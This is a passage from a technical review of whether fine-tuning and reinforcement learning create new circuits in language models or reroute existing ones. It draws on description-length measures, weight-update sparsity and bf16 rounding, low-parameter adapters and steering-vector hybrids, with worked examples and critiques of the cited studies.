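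Defenders of the measure can accept that only short programs give firm conclusions. They can also look at how a model learns, without having to find the shortest program. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define

EDL = (sum of the losses on n training examples) − n × L_test

where each loss is measured just before the model trains on that example, and L_test is the final model's average loss on new examples. Suppose five examples cost 8, 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits, and new examples cost the final model 2 bits each. The excess is 20 − 10 = 10 bits, an estimate of what the model absorbed that also helps on new examples. With random labels it is about zero, because memorizing them does not help with new examples.

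Donoway and colleagues distinguish eliciting an ability the model already has from teaching it a new one. In elicitation, the excess per example falls steadily as the dataset grows, but in teaching it can rise first, because the examples become more useful once the model has seen enough of the separate pieces. Their companion experiments in *Bits That Count* support the distinction. Teaching the model a relevant skill beforehand, such as multiplication, reduced the information needed for the later task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 and made the learning pattern look like elicitation.

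This evidence is more informative than a single long program, but the excess depends on the training algorithm. Learning an answer format can also produce similar changes in the curve unless the researcher scores only the answers. The theory so far covers only supervised fine-tuning.

### Small circuits and long lists

A new circuit can require less information than rerouting. Suppose a model has 10,000 features, and training adds a neuron that is active only when two of them are present and then promotes a third. Naming the three features takes about 3 × log₂ 10,000 ≈ 40 bits, plus a few for the connection strengths. If nothing in the base model computed this combination, the circuit is new despite its short description.

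Now suppose a company trains the model to apply one of the model's 16 existing skills to each of 1,000 products it already recognizes, and the assignments are arbitrary. Choosing one of 16 skills takes 4 bits, so the whole list takes 4,000 bits. The skills are unchanged and the model has only learned when to use them, but this rerouting takes about 100 times as much information as the new neuron.

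A defender can reply that these numbers are correct and that the words "new" and "rerouted" are misleading here. The base model lacked 40 bits in the first case and 4,000 in the second, and nobody could have worked out the company's assignments from the model. The defender can also vary the task to find out what kind of information was added. Doubling the number of products doubles the length of the list, while the neuron handles any number of inputs containing its two features without needing more bits. This test can identify memorization, but it can't show that the memorized information concerns when to use old circuits, since a list of new facts would grow in the same way.

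### The same behaviour from different computations

Two trained models that give identical answers have the same measured ability, so task complexity cannot distinguish them, even if training strengthened an old circuit in one and built a replacement in the other. The difference matters in *Represented but misread* (2026), which finds that post-training can change how a model reads out information it still represents. In some models, including Gemma 3, less of the information was also available at the position where the model answers. The length of a program that restores the old behaviour would not show which change had occurred.

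For some purposes this does not matter. A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights may want to know how little someone would need to add to obtain a dangerous ability, wherever the model computes it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest this application. Researchers who care about the computation could write it into the scoring rule, for example by accepting an answer only if it depends on the output of skill f. But they would then have to locate that output inside the network, so the measure would still depend on a choice of features.

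### Abilities that take computation to extract

A harder problem is that task complexity ignores how long a program runs. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself. Measured by Kolmogorov complexity, AlphaZero learned almost nothing, because the rules and the training algorithm are both simple and a short program could recreate the trained network by repeating the whole training process.

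The same applies to reinforcement learning in language models. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) argues that the useful information in this training lies entirely in the rewards, which provide at most one bit per attempt when answers are marked right or wrong. Eight attempts at each of 1,000 problems therefore provide at most 8,000 bits. If a short program can generate the problems and check the answers, the program doesn't even need to store these bits. Training could build an elaborate circuit this way, and the circuit's description length would remain negligible.

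Finzi and colleagues propose to limit the running time. Among programs that finish within a limit T, they choose the one that minimizes its own length plus the expected length of the data encoded with its help. This program's length is the epiplexity of the data. Their definition also allows the program to use a pretrained model, though they leave that application to others. If T is too short to repeat the training, the program must store more of the result, so its length increases. The measure then counts AlphaZero's strategies as new information, but the amount depends on the computation allowed. A defender can argue that the amount should depend on computation, because someone without enough of it to run the training can't use the ability.

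### Applying g to the output of f

If a model can perform skills f and g separately, a program can combine them by running the model twice and passing the first answer into the second request. This takes a line or two of Python, perhaps 100 characters, or 800 bits. The model Yuan and colleagues trained only on single string functions failed on most pairs, but running it twice should solve about 81% of them if the errors are independent. At that level of performance, the combined skill needs at most about 800 bits beyond the basic script, whether later training connects f to g or builds a new unit that replaces them.

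Even if a behavior has a short description, training may also fail to find it. Reinforcement learning alone did not teach the model in *Select and Improve* to chain algebra problems, although a short script could have sent it the sub-problems one at a time and passed each result to the next.

To study how the skills combine inside the network, a researcher must restrict the programs. The researcher could let them change the weights but require them to run the model once, with no written intermediate steps. The added information could still be small. In the earlier worked example, changing one entry of a matrix connected f to g. Identifying one entry in a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns takes 24 bits, and its new 16-bit value brings the total to 40 bits. This works only if the layers that perform g come after those that perform f.

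Questions that combine two facts suggest that the layer where a model stores a fact often limits how it can use that fact. To answer "Who is Bob's mother's boss?", a model must identify Bob's mother and then look up her boss. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, measured how many such questions and answers models of different sizes could learn. Their results suggest that a model must learn each fact twice to answer without written steps, but only once if it writes out the intermediate answer. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) explains that a single copy can fail when the first fact is stored in a later layer than the second, because the model then identifies Bob's mother too late to look up her boss.

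The order of the layers isn't the only obstacle. In that work, the model still failed to combine the two facts even when selected layers were trained so that the first fact came before the second. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) found a similar difficulty in larger models, with eight billion weights and pretrained on a trillion tokens. On very simple two-step questions about birth years, the best models scored about 50%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and most of this advantage disappeared after 500 tokens of background text.

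A second copy of a skill can change a network greatly while adding almost no new information. If the later layers represent their inputs the same way the earlier ones do, a program could copy the weights for g from an early layer to a later one with a single command. Ordinary training can't copy weights this way, so the network must learn the second copy from examples. A researcher who measured the information in those examples, or in the resulting weight update, could therefore report a large upper bound on the information added, even though the shortest description of the addition is only a few hundred bits.

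## Whether a sparse weight update can be a new circuit

If you subtract the base model's weights from its weights after reinforcement learning, many of the differences are exactly zero. Whether the update is too small to have built a new circuit, and so can only have rerouted existing ones, depends on the sense in which it is small.

### Four kinds of small update

A weight update can be small in several ways. It can change few weights, or it can have low rank, meaning that it reads from and writes to only a few directions. It can also have a small norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) or take few bits to describe. An update can be small in one of these ways and large in another. The four updates below all change a 100-by-100 matrix and have a norm of 1.

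| Update | Weights changed | Rank | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise one weight by 1 | 1 | 1 | About 13 bits for its position |
| Raise each diagonal weight by 0.1 | 100 | 100 | A short rule |
| Raise every weight by 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 | A short rule |
| Raise or lower every weight by 0.01 at random | 10,000 | Almost certainly 100 | 10,000 bits |

The norm of an update is a poor guide to what it does. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* describes an experiment on Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion weights. Further training by the model's developers raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, from 59.5% to 64.5%. Adding random noise of the same norm to the base model instead cut its accuracy to between 4% and 5%. Noise that also matched the real update's singular values, which are the strengths of its independent directions,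 did about as much damage. Two updates can therefore have the same norm and rank but opposite effects on accuracy.

Rank is also ambiguous because researchers measure it in different ways. Suppose an update has one direction of strength 10 and 100 directions of strength 1. Counting every direction with at least 1% of the greatest strength gives 101. The stable rank, which divides the sum of the squared strengths by the largest square, gives 200/100 = 2. Real updates have roughly this shape. For a small Qwen model fine-tuned on instructions in the same work, the count was 97% of the maximum, close to the 99.6% for noise, but the stable rank was 4.5 times lower than for noise.

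Even the better measure doesn't show what a model learned. In another experiment, one model was trained by DPO on real preferences, and a second was trained on the same pairs with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half of them. The first model ranked the preferred answer higher in 65% of new pairs, while the second was at chance. Their updates had nearly the same stable rank, and their strongest directions overlapped about as much as those of two runs on the real preferences. A low-rank update is therefore weak evidence for any of the four views unless a researcher also knows which features its directions connect.

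### Which weights reinforcement learning changes

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning makes small changes is a count of how many weights change. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after training with seven reinforcement learning methods, in which they include DPO. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same. The figure was 86% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained for more than 8,000 steps directly from a base model. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged.

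Nearly every matrix in the network had a similar share of changed weights. The main exception was the layer normalization weights, which hardly changed. The average rank of the updates was above 99% of the maximum.

Different runs also tended to change the same weights. Two runs that differed only in their random seed each changed about 37% of the weights, so by chance the second would have changed about 37% of those that the first changed, but it changed 60%. When two runs differed in seed, data and training method, one still changed 59% of the weights that the other changed, compared with 23% expected by chance.

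Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training but froze every weight that had not changed the first time. With PRIME, a method that also rewards intermediate steps, the model scored 72.2% on 500 mathematics problems, slightly above the 69.8% from training all the weights. Every weight ended within 0.0001 of its value in the fully trained model. The changed weights were therefore enough for the new ability, although finding them required a complete training run.

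The overlap between the updated weights doesn't show which computations changed, because under superposition each of these weights contributes to many computations. The base model does appear to contain a set of weights that reinforcement learning adjusts regardless of the data, which seems to favour the view that training reuses existing parts. But that set includes a tenth or a third of nearly every matrix, so it is not a circuit.

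The sparsity isn't specific to reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that sparsity mainly reflects how close the training text is to what the model would already write. If so, a sparse update suggests the model's behaviour needed little correction, but it doesn't show which circuits produced the correction.

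### Changes too small to store

Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Most of these models store their weights in bf16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant decimal digits. The gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the weight. Near 0.02 the gap is about 0.00012, so rounding discards any change smaller than half that, about 0.00006.

Reinforcement learning usually takes much smaller steps. At a typical learning rate of 0.000001, the standard optimizer, Adam, changes a weight by about 0.000001 per step. Training must push a weight of 0.02 in the same direction for about 60 steps before its stored value changes. A weight of 0.001 needs only about four, because the values that can be stored are much closer together near 0.001. The optimizer normally keeps a separate 32-bit copy of the weights, where the small changes can accumulate.

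*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that the training signal at each step implied a change in about 99% of the weights, yet about 99% of the bf16 weights stayed the same. *AuroraRL* (2026) similarly reports that only 1.27% of the weights that changed in 32-bit precision also changed in bf16.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, tested the rounding explanation by raising the learning rate, and most of the sparsity disappeared. They also criticized the usual way of counting unchanged weights. Mukherjee and colleagues had treated a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001, so a weight could double from 0.000001 to 0.000002 and still count as unchanged. When Zhu and colleagues compared the stored values exactly, the two training methods still differed, but the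 extent of the sparsity varied widely. Reinforcement learning had left between 36% and 92% of the weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning between 0.6% and 19%.

Zhu and colleagues think rounding is only part of the explanation. Small changes accumulate in the 32-bit copy, so a weight that training consistently pushes in one direction will eventually change in bf16 too. They argue that the base model's structure influences where the larger changes occur. In five runs from the same model with different data and methods, the changed weights overlapped by about 0.58 in one layer, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance. But rounding alone would produce some of this overlap, because small weights change more easily in every run. A fairer baseline would use randomly chosen weights of the same sizes.

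The changes that rounding hides can have large effects. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, tested a model on 64 logic puzzles after a single training step. In 32-bit precision, its accuracy rose from 17% to 84%, while the bf16 copy was still at 19% after three steps. A researcher who compared only the bf16 copies would have seen almost no update.

In this case, the norm does limit what training could have built. If features a and b have directions of length 1, the virtual weight between them, u_aᵀWv_b, cannot change by more than the norm of the update ΔW. A step that changes every weight in a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns by 0.000001 has a norm of about 0.002, so no virtual weight through that matrix can have gone from absent to strong. The gain must have come from many small changes, which makes it more likely that training reused existing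 circuits than built new ones. This also supports the sceptic's view, since no short list of changed connections would describe the update. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model reasoned better or only finished and formatted more of its answers.

The share of changed weights also depends on the optimizer. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) replaced Adam with the simpler stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Adam adjusts the step size for each weight, so even a weight with a very weak training signal takes a step of ordinary size. With SGD, a weak signal produces a tiny step, and rounding removes nearly all of these. On Qwen3-8B, Adam changed about 9% of the weights and SGD about 0.01%, yet the average scores on six benchmarks were 55.6% and 55.8%. The benchmark tables compare the optimizers only with each other, so they don't show how much ability either one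 added. But if similar models can result from changing 9% or 0.01% of the weights, neither percentage measures how much new circuitry the ability needs.

### Thirteen numbers

An update can also be tiny in bits while changing nearly every weight. The 26-byte update in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* is the most extreme example. The method, TinyLoRA, first finds the two strongest input directions and the two strongest output directions of each weight matrix. It then keeps these fixed and trains only how strongly each input direction drives each output direction:

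W′ = W + U S (t₁P₁ + t₂P₂ + …) Vᵀ

The columns of V are the two input directions, the columns of U are the two output directions, and S contains their original strengths. Each P is a fixed random 2×2 matrix. The trained numbers are t₁, t₂ and so on, and many weight matrices share them. The update to each matrix has rank at most 2, but it generally changes every weight.

Training 13 such numbers with reinforcement learning on GSM8K raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion weights, from 76% to 91%. Differences in prompting or scoring could account for much of this gain, because the same work also lists the model's GSM8K accuracy before this training as 88.2%, a figure taken from another group's tests. The results on harder problems are more convincing. Across six mathematics benchmarks, training 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds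 of the gain from training all the weights.

This result favours the view that newness is an amount of information, since 26 bytes is only 208 bits and the base model must have supplied almost everything else. A new circuit could fit in 208 bits, because a new neuron that combines two features may take only about 40 bits to describe. But TinyLoRA cannot add an arbitrary neuron, because in each matrix it can only rescale or join directions that the matrix already used heavily. These changes could still combine into a new computation through the network's nonlinear steps, though 13 shared numbers give training little control over what that computation would be.

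*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* suggests that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, perhaps by writing longer answers. That would be rerouting, similar to what happened when a single number removed a small model's German. The result depends on the model and the training method. With 13 numbers, supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% on GSM8K. Llama models needed about ten times as many numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining, so some of their improvement could come from recall.

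### One direction per matrix

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, used a less extreme restriction. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples written by DeepSeek R1. They added a rank-1 adapter, which reads from one direction and writes to one direction, to each of the 448 weight matrices. They trained both directions, and the adapters together had less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model.

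| Benchmark | Before training | Rank-1 adapters | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% |

The adapters recovered between 73% and 90% of the gain from training all the weights. The 73% figure is uncertain because it comes from a competition of about 30 problems, where the adapters and full training differed by three problems.

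An adapter's activity at each token is a single number, so a researcher can look for the texts on which it is active. One adapter responded to the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write before reconsidering an answer. Ward and colleagues used a language model to judge the adapters and rated 22% as having one clear meaning, about the same rate as for ordinary neurons. When they trained a sparse autoencoder on all 448 activity values together, 62% of its features met the same standard.

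These findings give some support to the view that researchers can divide an update into meaningful parts, but they don't establish that the parts are new circuits. An adapter that responds to "Wait" may be reading a feature the base model already had, and its output may drive an existing circuit. Attempts to test this by steering the model along the adapters' directions were inconclusive, because the effects appeared only at more than 50 times the normal strength.

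Both restricted methods also show only that a small update is enough for much of the gain, not what ordinary training does. A model free to change all its weights could reach the same score in another way, including by building circuits that the restricted update could not. Ward and colleagues expect that training on more data would add circuits missing from their model.

### A complete circuit in four numbers

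The neuron from the example of skills f and g, which is active only when two features are both present, shows that even an extremely small update can be a new circuit. For features x and y that are each 0 or 1, it computes

ReLU(x + y − 1)

This is the logical operation AND, which no weighted sum of x and y can compute. Suppose ax + by + c did. The output must be 0 when both features are absent, so c is 0. It must also be 0 when only one is present, so a and b are 0. But then the output would be 0 when both are present, where it should be 1. If no part of the base model responded to the combination, the neuron performs a computation that the model did not have and could not have produced by rescaling its separate responses to x and y.

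If x and y each have their own input to the neuron, the circuit needs two input weights, the offset of −1 and one output weight. Adding it to a model with 7.6 billion weights would leave more than 99.9999999% of them unchanged. Superposition makes the circuit larger, because each feature is a direction spread over, say, 4,096 dimensions. The neuron then needs 4,096 input weights, 4,096 output weights and an offset, or about one in a million of the model's weights.

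This update is also small in the other three senses. It changes one row of one matrix and one column of another, so each change has rank 1. If the directions for x and y are orthogonal unit vectors, the change to the input weights has a norm of about 1.4. That is less than 2% of the norm of a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and typical weights of 0.02, which is about 82. The circuit takes only about 40 bits to describe once the features are known. The example therefore refutes any general argument that a small update must be rerouting.

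Whether reinforcement learning builds neurons like this is a separate question. A norm of 1.4 spread over 4,096 input weights means that each must change by about 0.02. At 0.000001 per step, that takes at least 22,000 steps in a constant direction, while many of the runs described here lasted a few hundred. Training could need fewer steps if it started from a neuron that already responded to both features, which would be partly reuse, or if it spread the change across many neurons, which would not look like a single new neuron.

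### One weight and a million connections

Counting changed weights also misleads because features rarely correspond to individual weights. Suppose a 100-by-100 matrix W maps one layer to a later one, and each layer has 1,000 features sharing 100 dimensions. W has 10,000 weights, but there are a million virtual weights, one for each pair of an earlier and a later feature.

Now raise the weight in row i and column j by 1. The virtual weight from feature b to feature a changes by

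(entry i of u_a) × (entry j of v_b)

A direction of length 1 in 100 dimensions has entries of about 0.1, positive or negative, so the product of two entries, one from each direction in a pair, is roughly 0.01 in size. This is true of every pair, so even the sparsest possible update, a change to a single weight, slightly changes a million connections.

Conversely, adding a single connection can change every weight. The update ΔW = u_a v_bᵀ raises the virtual weight from b to a by 1. The entry in row i and column j is again the product of two numbers of about 0.1, so all 10,000 weights change by roughly 0.01. Interference also changes the other virtual weights, by about 0.1 for the 1,998 pairs that share either a or b and by about 0.01 for the rest.

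| Update | Weights changed | Virtual weights changed | Rank | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise one weight by 1 | 1 | 1,000,000, by about 0.01 each | 1 | 1 |
| Connect one pair of features | 10,000, by about 0.01 each | 1 by 1, the others by much less | 1 | 1 |

A researcher who counted only changed weights would wrongly judge the sparse update to be the more specific one, when it is the dense update that makes a specific connection. The comparison favours the view that decomposing the weights lets us tell new circuits from rerouted ones again, because a decomposition into components would describe the dense update as one change. But that view needs a trustworthy list of components, because without one a sceptic can point out that every weight change alters every connection.

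A dense change is also much easier to make with small training steps. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a connection of strength 1 requires each weight to change by about 0.00024. At 0.000001 per step, that takes about 240 steps if they all move the weight in the same direction. Building one strong neuron from nothing would take about 90 times as long. Short runs of reinforcement learning are therefore more likely to connect existing features than to build strong new neurons, and connecting existing features is the change that is hardest to classify as new or rerouted.

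### How rounding can disguise a connection

Rounding can turn a dense update with a low rank into a sparse one with a high rank. Suppose the weights in the 100 × 100 matrix follow a bell curve with a typical size of 0.1, and training adds a connection of strength 0.01 between two features. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose every weight changes by 0.0001. In bf16, the change registers only in weights smaller than about 0.03, so the stored update leaves about three-quarters of the weights unchanged, even though training adjusted all of them to make one connection.

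Rounding can also raise the rank. An update with rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.25) has rank 1, because the second row is half the first. If rounding removes the 0.25, the rows become (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0). Neither is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2. In a large matrix, removing thousands of scattered entries can raise the rank much further. This could explain why Mukherjee and colleagues observed updates that were sparse, present in nearly every matrix and almost full rank.

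*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* found signs of this in the reinforcement learning stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model. The update's norm was less than 0.5% of the weights' norm, and 52% of its entries were exactly zero. Only 3% of its directions were stronger than rounding alone could produce. But rounding can't explain every high-rank update, since fine-tuning runs that kept their weights in 32-bit precision also had long tails of weak directions.

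### Where the position of a changed weight matters

Some choices of axes in a network are arbitrary. An attention head uses one matrix to read information from earlier tokens and another to write it into the residual stream. A researcher can build a rotation into the first matrix and its inverse into the second without changing the head's output. But if the head has 128 dimensions, an update that changed one weight before the rotation will usually change 128 weights after it. The number of changed weights in these matrices therefore depends partly on the choice of axes, not only on what the head computes.

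Zhu and colleagues used such rotations, along with a reordering of the heads, to test whether the base model's structure determines which weights training changes. They altered two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing its behaviour and then trained it. In those layers, the positions of the changed weights no longer matched those from an ordinary run, while in the other layers they still matched closely. They take this as evidence that the model's structure steers the updates. But the positions would also stop matching if training had made exactly the same change to the computation, because after the rotation that change falls on different weights.

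Neurons are different, because the nonlinear step acts on each one separately, so a rotation would change what they compute. If all the weights into a neuron are unchanged, it still computes the same function of its inputs. A very sparse update can therefore be some evidence for reuse. Suppose each neuron has 4,096 input weights and training changes weights at random positions. If training changes 10% of the weights, nearly every neuron has about 400 changed input weights. If it changes only 0.01%, as SGD did in Qwen3-8B, the average neuron has 0.4 changed input weights, and about two-thirds of neurons have none. That would be substantial evidence for reuse, though the count ignored changes smaller than 0.00001.

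A neuron can take part in a new circuit even if training doesn't change its weights. Suppose a neuron in the base model computes x AND y, and training changes an earlier layer so that a feature z now produces the signal that y used to produce. The neuron then responds to x AND z, a combination that may have had no effect in the base model.

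## Whether steering and shared feature dictionaries reveal old mechanisms

Researchers can also look for old mechanisms without comparing weights. They leave the base model's weights unchanged and add a steering vector, a direction in the activations chosen to produce some behaviour. If the steered base model performs as well as the trained model, this suggests, but does not prove, that the base model already had the mechanism and that training only made the model use it. A related method uses one shared feature dictionary for both models and looks for features that only the trained model has.

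### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base model

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) applied the steering argument to nine reasoning models. Reinforcement learning alone produced four of them, the Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) models. Another four came from distillation, which here means fine-tuning on answers written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The ninth, QwQ-32B, went through both kinds of training.

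The method, which they call constructive model diffing, has four steps:

1. The trained model answers about 12,000 questions. A small sparse autoencoder with 5 to 15 features sorts the sentences of these answers into categories, and a language model names each one, for example "Problem Decomposition" or "Answer Declarations".
2. The base model reads answers that the trained model wrote to another set of questions. The researchers mark each position where the base model's most probable next token differs from the one the trained model wrote.
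3. At these positions, they train one vector per category to make the base model predict the trained model's token. A small network, trained along with the vectors, sets how strongly to apply them.
4. The two models then answer new questions together, as a hybrid. Where they agree on the next token, the hybrid writes it. Where they disagree, the trained model's activations determine the category, and the base model picks the token with the matching vector added to its activations.

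Dictionaries this small avoid most of the instability of large ones. When Venhoff and colleagues trained one model's autoencoder with five random seeds, an average of 93% of the features matched between runs.

They measured success as the share of the trained model's gain that the hybrid recovers:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (trained − base)

On GSM8K, for example, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5%, the trained model ORZ-32B 97.2% and the hybrid 95.5%, a recovery of about 94%.

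| Trained model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | 1,000 other MATH problems | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 83% | 95% | 107% | 5–7% |
| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 71% | 83% | 88% | 5–9% |
| ORZ-7B | Reinforcement learning | 88% | 50% | 49% | 6–7% |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 94% | 60% | 49% | 12% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Distillation | −3% | 6% | −9% | 12–16% |
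| R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | −3% | 1% | −6% | 13–18% |
| R1-Distill-14B | Distillation | 22% | 18% | 15% | 13–15% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 32% | 15% | 13% | 23–24% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 29% | 14% | 16% | 22–29% |

Recovery averaged 76% for the models trained by reinforcement learning alone. Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 11% for distillation, but their results give that figure only if QwQ-32B is included. The four purely distilled models average about 8.5%. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning behaviours it already has, while distillation adds new ones.

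Recovery averaged 76%, but it differed between small and large models. On the two sets of MATH problems, which are harder than GSM8K, recovery was 83% to 107% for the two smaller ORZ models but only 49% to 60% for the two larger ones. In the larger models, about half of the gain on these harder problems came from something the hybrid lacks.

Venhoff and colleagues tested whether each part of the hybrid matters by randomizing parts of the 1.5B and 32B ORZ hybrids. The intact hybrids recovered about 77% of the gain, averaged over GSM8K and MATH500. Applying a randomly chosen category's vector reduced this to between 20% and 28%. Replacing the vectors with random directions of the same length made both hybrids worse than the base model, at −28% and −13%. Randomizing the category as well gave −8% and −1%. Steering at random positions gave −8% for the smaller hybrid and 28% for the larger one.

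These controls rule out the possibility that any disturbance of the base model would have helped. But they can't show that the mechanisms were old, because a hybrid whose vectors added new mechanisms would also fail without those vectors.

### What steering can add to a base model

Steering can create a computation that the base model did not perform. Suppose a neuron in the base model computes ReLU(x + y), where x and y are each 0 or 1. A steering vector that lowers the neuron's input by 1 turns it into the AND neuron from the earlier examples, ReLU(x + y − 1). If no other part of the base model computed this AND, steering has produced a new computation without changing any weights.

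An elaborate circuit would need suitable shifts in many neurons at once, which 15 vectors are unlikely to produce. The success of the ORZ hybrids therefore makes reuse likely but doesn't prove it. The trained parts are also larger than the number of vectors suggests. In a model with 1,536 dimensions, 15 vectors contain about 23,000 numbers, and the network that sets their strength contains nearly 800,000. Venhoff and colleagues point out that this network controls only the steering strength, while the category determines the direction.

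A more serious objection is that the hybrid uses the trained model at every token, so the steering could carry enough information to specify the answer. In an answer of 1,000 tokens with 8% steered, the choice among up to 15 categories at each of 80 positions can convey about 310 bits in total. The choice of which 80 positions to steer can convey about 400 more. A final answer below 1,000 takes only 10 bits. This rough count weakens Venhoff and colleagues' argument that such sparse steering can't carry enough information to produce correct answers token by token.

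Steering with a category such as "Performing Calculations" is unlikely to pass on an answer, but the disagreement between the base and trained models can be a hint. If the base model is about to write a wrong digit and the trained model gives another digit a higher probability, steering starts at exactly that digit.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that inserting a few of a trained model's tokens into a base model's answers can recover most of the gain from training, without any steering vectors. They used Qwen3-4B-Base and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. On 120 AIME problems, the base model solved 10.0% and the trained model 19.3%. They then generated answers with the base model, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised the score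 to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain.

The trained model chose the borrowed tokens, so this result does not show whether the base model could have performed the computation behind that choice. The hybrid of Venhoff and colleagues gets much less information from the trained model at each step. A category carries at most 4 bits, whereas a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 17. Their result is therefore better evidence for old mechanisms, but it has the same weakness to a smaller degree.

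Deciding when to use a mechanism may also require a new circuit. Suppose the base model can already check a calculation when a prompt asks for it, and training builds a new circuit that detects when a calculation needs checking. The hybrid takes its detector from the trained model, so results from it can't show whether the base model already had one.

Such a detector is probably not a simple rule. When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to write "Wait" whenever it started a new section right after a formula, accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. They also examined 38 correct answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times. Less than 3% of the borrowed tokens were openings or pause words, including "Wait", and about three-quarters were ordinary changes of wording.

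To test for an old detector, one could choose the category from the base model's activations instead of the trained model's. If recovery stayed high, the base model would already contain the information needed to decide when to apply each mechanism.

### A direction that triggers backtracking

Low recovery is harder to interpret than high recovery. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that a weakness in how they trained the vectors could explain the poor results for distilled models. Earlier work on one of the same model pairs, Llama-3.1-8B and R1-Distill-8B, suggests another explanation.

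Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. They had the distilled model write reasoning traces and used a language model to find the backtracking in them. They then ran both the base and distilled models on these traces and recorded activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each instance of backtracking. From these they subtracted each model's average activations to get a steering vector for each model.

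The vectors from the base and distilled models were similar (cosine similarity of about 0.74). The base model's vector made the distilled model backtrack about as effectively as the distilled model's own. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The base model's vector did not directly raise the probability of words like "wait", so its effect depended on later computation in the distilled model.

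This looks like the case of connecting skill f to skill g, because the direction existed in the base model and training made later layers respond to it differently. Ward and colleagues call this repurposing, but the link from the direction to backtracking could equally count as part of a new circuit. The result also shows that failing to steer the base model does not mean every part of the mechanism is new. For this pair, the constructed hybrid recovered almost nothing, although the base model already had one of the directions involved.

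The evidence comes from a single distilled model. Ward and colleagues measured backtracking by counting the words "wait" and "hmm", so a base model that changed course using different words would have scored zero. Random noise also made the distilled model write "Wait" more often, though the vector had a larger effect. The direction is active in much of the text and doesn't reliably predict when the model will backtrack. Ward and colleagues suspect it is one of several signals that work together.

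### Changes in how reasoning unfolds

Single directions may miss changes in how a computation develops over a whole answer. In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) described this development with a switching dynamical system. They recorded a model's activations at the end of each sentence and compressed them into a short vector z. They assumed that the model is in one of a few hidden states s, each with its own rule for the next sentence:

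z_next = A_s z + b_s + noise

A table gives the probability that the model moves from each state to every other state. Some of the fitted states matched recognizable stages of reasoning, such as checking work or giving the final answer.

Three distilled models and QwQ-32B all moved between states less randomly than their base models. On a scale where 0 means that every next state is equally likely, the score rose from 0.39 in the base model to 0.61 in the trained model for the smallest pair, and from 0.55 to 0.60 for the largest. Other measures changed less consistently. For example, the tendency to stay in one state rose clearly in Llama-8B but hardly changed in Qwen-14B.

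Harrasse and colleagues conclude that training reorganized the models' internal dynamics as a whole. But each model generated its own answers, so part of the difference may come from the text. If a model writes in clear stages, its activations will probably move in clear stages too. Running both models on the same traces, as Ward and colleagues did, would separate the effect of the text from changes in the internal dynamics.

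The base and trained models shared some of their dynamics. Rules fitted to the base model lost an average of 25% of their predictive accuracy when applied to the trained model, while rules fitted to the trained model lost 17% when applied to the base model. Harrasse and colleagues take this to mean that training elaborated a structure the base model already had.

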